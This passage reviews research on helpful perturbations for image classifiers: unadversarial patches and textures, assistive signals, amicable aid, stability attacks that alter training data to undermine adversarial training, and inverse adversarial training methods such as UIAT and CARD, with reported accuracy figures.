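Designing a texture for a whole three-dimensional object also requires a renderer, a program that draws the object, here in a random position against a random background. Ordinary renderers provide no gradient, so Salman and colleagues recorded which point of the texture appears at each pixel and used that map to pass the gradient back to the texture, ignoring effects such as lighting.

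They tested the patches on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. A patch covering 5% of the image, or a little over a fifth of its width, raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. They applied the corruption after adding the patch, so it damaged the patch too. Neither the patch nor the network had been trained on these corruptions. QR codes read by ordinary decoding software did much worse.

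In AirSim, a simulator for drones and other vehicles, researchers applied textures designed to help a classifier to a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a truck, and viewed each from 1,000 camera positions in each of five places. The network recognised the textured objects more often than the originals, in clear weather and in bad. It recognised a plain white jet less often than the standard one, so a lighter colour does not explain the gain. In a landing test, a drone that estimated its position from pictures of the pad landed faster and more reliably when the pad had an optimised texture.

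In the last test, Salman and colleagues printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without its patch. The patches raised the number of correct labels from 27 to 48 out of 72. Accuracy rose most for a toy racing car, from 22% to 83%, but reached only 44% for an eggnog container. The test is small, but it shows that the patches can still help when they are printed and photographed with a phone in real light.

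A patch of this kind works partly as a label that networks can recognise but people cannot. This is not a drawback on a landing pad, but a patch on the wrong object could cause a mistake. The patch is trained only on images of its own class, so training does not penalise effects on other objects. The method is closely related to the one for adversarial patches, which are stickers that make a classifier return a label the attacker chose.

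### Signals that help one network and mislead another

In *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) hoped that a carmaker could design cars that every company's vision system recognises more easily. They formally define an assistive signal as one that leaves a correct label unchanged and raises the network's confidence in it. Their experiments go beyond this definition, because the network initially mislabels many of the images and objects.

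They used a renderer that provides gradients, so they could optimise a patch for many views and lighting conditions at once. They tested five digital models, including a car and a traffic sign, from three views each. Without a patch, the network mislabelled 8 of the 15 views. Patches optimised on flat photographs corrected none of these errors. With patches optimised through the renderer, the network labelled all 15 views correctly, with confidence between 0.54 and 0.97.

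The evidence that such designs help other networks is weaker. Pestana and colleagues covered a car with a texture designed for one of four networks and showed it to the other three, again from three views. The label was right in 17 of the 36 combinations, compared with 6 for the original car. When they left the windows, lights and tyres alone but changed the rest more strongly, only 3 of the 36 labels were right. A texture that helps one network can even act as an attack on another. InceptionV3 recognised the original car from two of the three views, but from none when the car had a strong texture designed for another network.

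They also altered flat images in advance and then attacked them. Under PGD attacks with a limit of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the VGG-16 network correctly classified 59.2% of the altered images and 1.4% of the originals. A linear classifier shows why this can work. A helpful alteration and an attack of the same size change the true label's score by equal and opposite amounts, so robust accuracy on the altered images equals natural accuracy on the originals.

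(Pestana and colleagues write that the alterations also drastically raised accuracy without an attack. This is true of VGG-16, which rose from 68.7% to 89.8%, but their table has ShuffleNetV2 falling from 80.3% to 77.6%. A successful search for helpful changes on the same network could not lower its accuracy, so that figure suggests a flaw in the search or in the table.)

### Help that destroys the picture

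*Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) removed the requirement that the change be small. It defines an aid as a perturbation that minimises the loss for the true label within a budget, whether or not the network already classified the image correctly. The weak aid has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 1.6 times the usual 8/255. The strong aid has a budget of 10, which does not constrain pixels that range from 0 to 1.

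The weak aid raised the accuracy of all three tested networks to 100% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The strong aid raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.79% to 97.45% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.15% to 87.62% on ImageNet. Every weak perturbation also fits within the strong aid's larger budget, so the strong aid's lower scores come from its coarse steps.

The strong aid destroys the visible content of the image, yet the network usually returns the right label with high confidence. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the network's decision regions. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and the region a network labels "otterhound" extends far beyond pictures of otterhounds. An aid moves an image away from natural images while keeping it in the correct region, or moving it there if it started outside. In their measurements on CIFAR-100, the distance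 from natural images grew with the size of the change allowed, as this account predicts.

### How the definitions differ

Tao and colleagues define a hypocritical example more narrowly than any of these.

| Alteration | Input misclassified before? | Must the change be small? | Who knows the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocritical example | Always | Yes | The false friend |
| Unadversarial patch or texture | Sometimes | No | The object's designer |
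| Assistive signal | Not by definition, but often in the tests | No | The object's designer |
| Amicable aid | Sometimes | Only for the weak aid | Whoever alters the image |

Altering single photographs has limited practical value because it requires knowing the label, and someone who already knows what a picture contains has no need to classify it. Salman and colleagues remark that a person who controls every pixel could simply write the label into the image. Patches and textures avoid this objection because the designer labels the object once, for example as a landing pad, and the network then has to find it in scenes that nobody has labelled.

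Kim and colleagues also looked for a universal aid, a single perturbation that helps the network classify many images of different classes. In principle, someone could add it without knowing what an image shows. It is harder to find than a universal attack, because the same shift must bring every image into its own correct region, while an attack only has to push each image out. Training the network on images with noise added in directions where natural images hardly vary made universal aids more effective. But the researchers tested each perturbation on the same images they had used to find it, so the results do not show that it would help with new ones.

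A network's sensitivity to such patterns is therefore useful when the pattern stays on an object of the right class and the network in use responds to it as intended. It is harmful when the pattern appears only during testing or ends up on the wrong object. It can also be harmful when the network is trained on images with the pattern and then has to work on images without it.

### Helpful changes to training images

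Earlier attacks on training data slightly changed the images, left the labels correct and aimed to lower the natural accuracy of networks trained on them. Adversarial training resists many of these attacks. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, asked whether networks adversarially trained on altered data are also robust. They call an attempt to prevent that robustness by altering the data a stability attack. For example, an organisation that has to release data might use one to stop competitors from training robust models on it.

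Their theoretical model resembles the constructed distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, except that the strong feature also follows a bell curve. The strong feature has mean y, the label, and each of the d weak features has mean ηy. All features have standard deviation σ. The best ordinary classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of η. The robust classifier uses only the strong feature.

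With η = 0.03, d = 10,000 and σ = 1/3, the ordinary classifier's natural accuracy is almost exactly 100%, and the robust one's is 99.87%. Under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, the ordinary classifier is almost always wrong, while the robust one is right 99.76% of the time.

Now suppose that someone shifts every feature of every training example by ε = 0.06 towards its label. The means become (1 + ε)y and (η + ε)y, so the classes are easier to separate. Adversarial training with budget ε then searches for the worst perturbation. For a linear classifier with positive weights, this shifts every feature back by ε:

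(1 + ε) − ε = 1 and (η + ε) − ε = η.

These are the original means, so minimising the adversarial risk on the altered data is the same as minimising the natural risk on the original data, which gives the ordinary classifier. The alteration cancels the attack that would otherwise have made the weak features useless. This result is Theorem 2 of the paper, and it covers only linear classifiers.

The next table follows the mean of one weak feature for the label +1, assuming that the classifier gives the feature a positive weight.

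| Training data | Training budget | Mean before the attack | Mean after the attack | Resulting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.03 | Robust |
| Shifted away from the label | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 | Robust |
| Shifted towards the label | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Ordinary |
| Shifted towards the label | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | Robust |

In the second row, a negative weight would not make the feature useful either, because each unit of weight would add 0.03 to the true label's score while the attack would subtract 0.06. In this model, robust training therefore fails only when the changes to the training data are helpful, not when they are harmful.

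The last row shows the proposed remedy, a larger training budget. In this model the budget must be at least ε + η, because a smaller one leaves the weak features with a positive mean. For other data, Tao and colleagues prove that 2ε is always enough. If someone has moved a training image by at most ε, every image within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the altered copy. The worst loss within 2ε of the copy is therefore at least as high as the worst loss within ε of the original, so if the first is low, the second must be low too. The guarantee is of little use if training cannot make the first loss low, which becomes harder as the budget grows. It also covers only the training images.

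### The experiment and the cost of the remedy

To test this on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at a small budget of 2/255. They then used PGD to alter every training image by up to 8/255 to lower this network's loss for the true label. A slightly robust network worked best for this. The theory had suggested as much, because the weak features in its model can withstand shifts smaller than η.

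The table gives the results of plain adversarial training on the different sets of images. All tests used unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training images | Training budget | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Altered to raise the loss | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Altered to lower the loss | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
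| Altered to lower the loss | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The helpful changes lowered robust accuracy by 11.6 points and raised natural accuracy by 5.9 points. A developer who checked only natural accuracy would prefer the network trained on the altered images. The pattern was the same on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the altered images also lowered the robustness of five other network designs.

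Raising the training budget to 14/255 restored robustness but lowered natural accuracy by eight points. The resulting natural accuracy was about two points lower than with ordinary adversarial training on the original images, a difference close to the variation between runs. TRADES did best with a budget of 12/255, reaching 79.63% natural and 47.83% robust accuracy. The developer also has to find the right budget by trial, which takes a lot of computation because every attempt is a full adversarial training run.

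These results lie along the usual trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. The helpful changes strengthen non-robust features, and a larger budget removes them again. Tao and colleagues supported this explanation with the relabelling test of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network trains on images perturbed towards random classes and relabelled to match. The new network classified 56.77% of ordinary test images correctly when the perturbations came from the manipulated network, compared with 27.46% when they came from a network adversarially trained on the original images. The manipulated network had therefore learned non-robust features that were much more predictive.

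Ordinary training on the altered images instead lowered natural accuracy from 94.23% to 75.92%. The network probably came to rely on the added patterns, which unaltered test images lack.

The attack needs control over much of the training set. Robust accuracy under PGD was 37.61% when all the training images were altered, 46.98% when 40% were original, 50.56% when 80% were original, and 50.63% when all were original.

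*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) used the same kind of perturbation on CIFAR-100 with a training budget of 4/255. Larger changes to the training data lowered robust test accuracy further and narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on new images altered in the same way. A developer who validates on held-out altered images could therefore mistake the small gap for a sign that training went well.

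### Helpful copies as training targets

A developer can also use helpful perturbations during training without leaving them in the data. TRADES pulls the prediction for an attacked image towards the prediction for the original, even if the original prediction is wrong. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, replaced this target with the prediction for a helpfully perturbed copy, which they call an inverse adversarial example. If the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", TRADES pulls the prediction for the attacked copy towards "dog". A helpful perturbation might change these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, and their method would then pull the prediction towards "cat".

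Their loss is

−log p_Y(x_adv) + λ·KL( p(x_inv) ‖ p(x_adv) ),

where x_adv is the attacked copy, x_inv is the helpful copy and λ sets the weight of the second term. Squeeze training, the method of Li and colleagues, also compares a helpful copy with a harmful one, but it applies the cross-entropy to the original image.

Finding a separate helpful perturbation for each image nearly doubles the computation needed for the search. Dong and colleagues therefore keep one perturbation per class, with a budget of 4/255, and update it with one gradient step per batch. They also average the target predictions over successive passes through the data. They call the full method universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT). The table compares it with other methods on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. HAT is an earlier method that also aims to improve the trade-off.

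| Training | CIFAR-10: natural | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: natural | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.80% | 47.68% | 57.39% | 23.18% |
| TRADES | 82.45% | 48.88% | 54.36% | 23.14% |
| HAT | 84.86% | 48.85% | 58.73% | 23.34% |
| UIAT | 85.01% | 49.11% | 59.55% | 25.73% |

UIAT has the highest natural and robust accuracy on both datasets, although its lead over HAT on CIFAR-10 is less than 0.3 points. The helpful targets account for only part of UIAT's performance. With a separate perturbation for each image and none of the refinements, the method reached 83.97% natural and 48.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely better than plain adversarial training. Sharing one perturbation per class raised natural accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.7, and the other refinements recovered that loss.

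The gain in robustness also depends on the size of the attack. When models were trained with perturbations of 8/255, UIAT was more robust than TRADES to attacks up to that size but less robust to larger ones. Training with larger perturbations restores the advantage. At 16/255, a version of UIAT that takes less compute had a robust accuracy of 21.96%, compared with 18.70% for TRADES, and their natural accuracy was equal.

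*CARD* (October 2026) applies the idea to distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. In CARD, the teacher also learns from the student. The method searches for a perturbed copy of each image that lowers the student's loss, then trains the teacher's output on the original image towards the student's output on that copy. Since the search may leave the image unchanged, an exact search can never increase the student's loss. The student's label can still be wrong. For an image of a cat, raising the probability of "cat" from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the loss, but the student still answers "dog" if that label has a probability of 0.5.

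Training a network on image copies perturbed to help it does not make it immune to such perturbations. Dong and colleagues found that their network resisted harmful perturbations better than the TRADES network did at budgets up to 8/255, but helpful ones still easily led it to the right label. Someone could therefore still make the network look more accurate than it is by adding helpful perturbations to its inputs.
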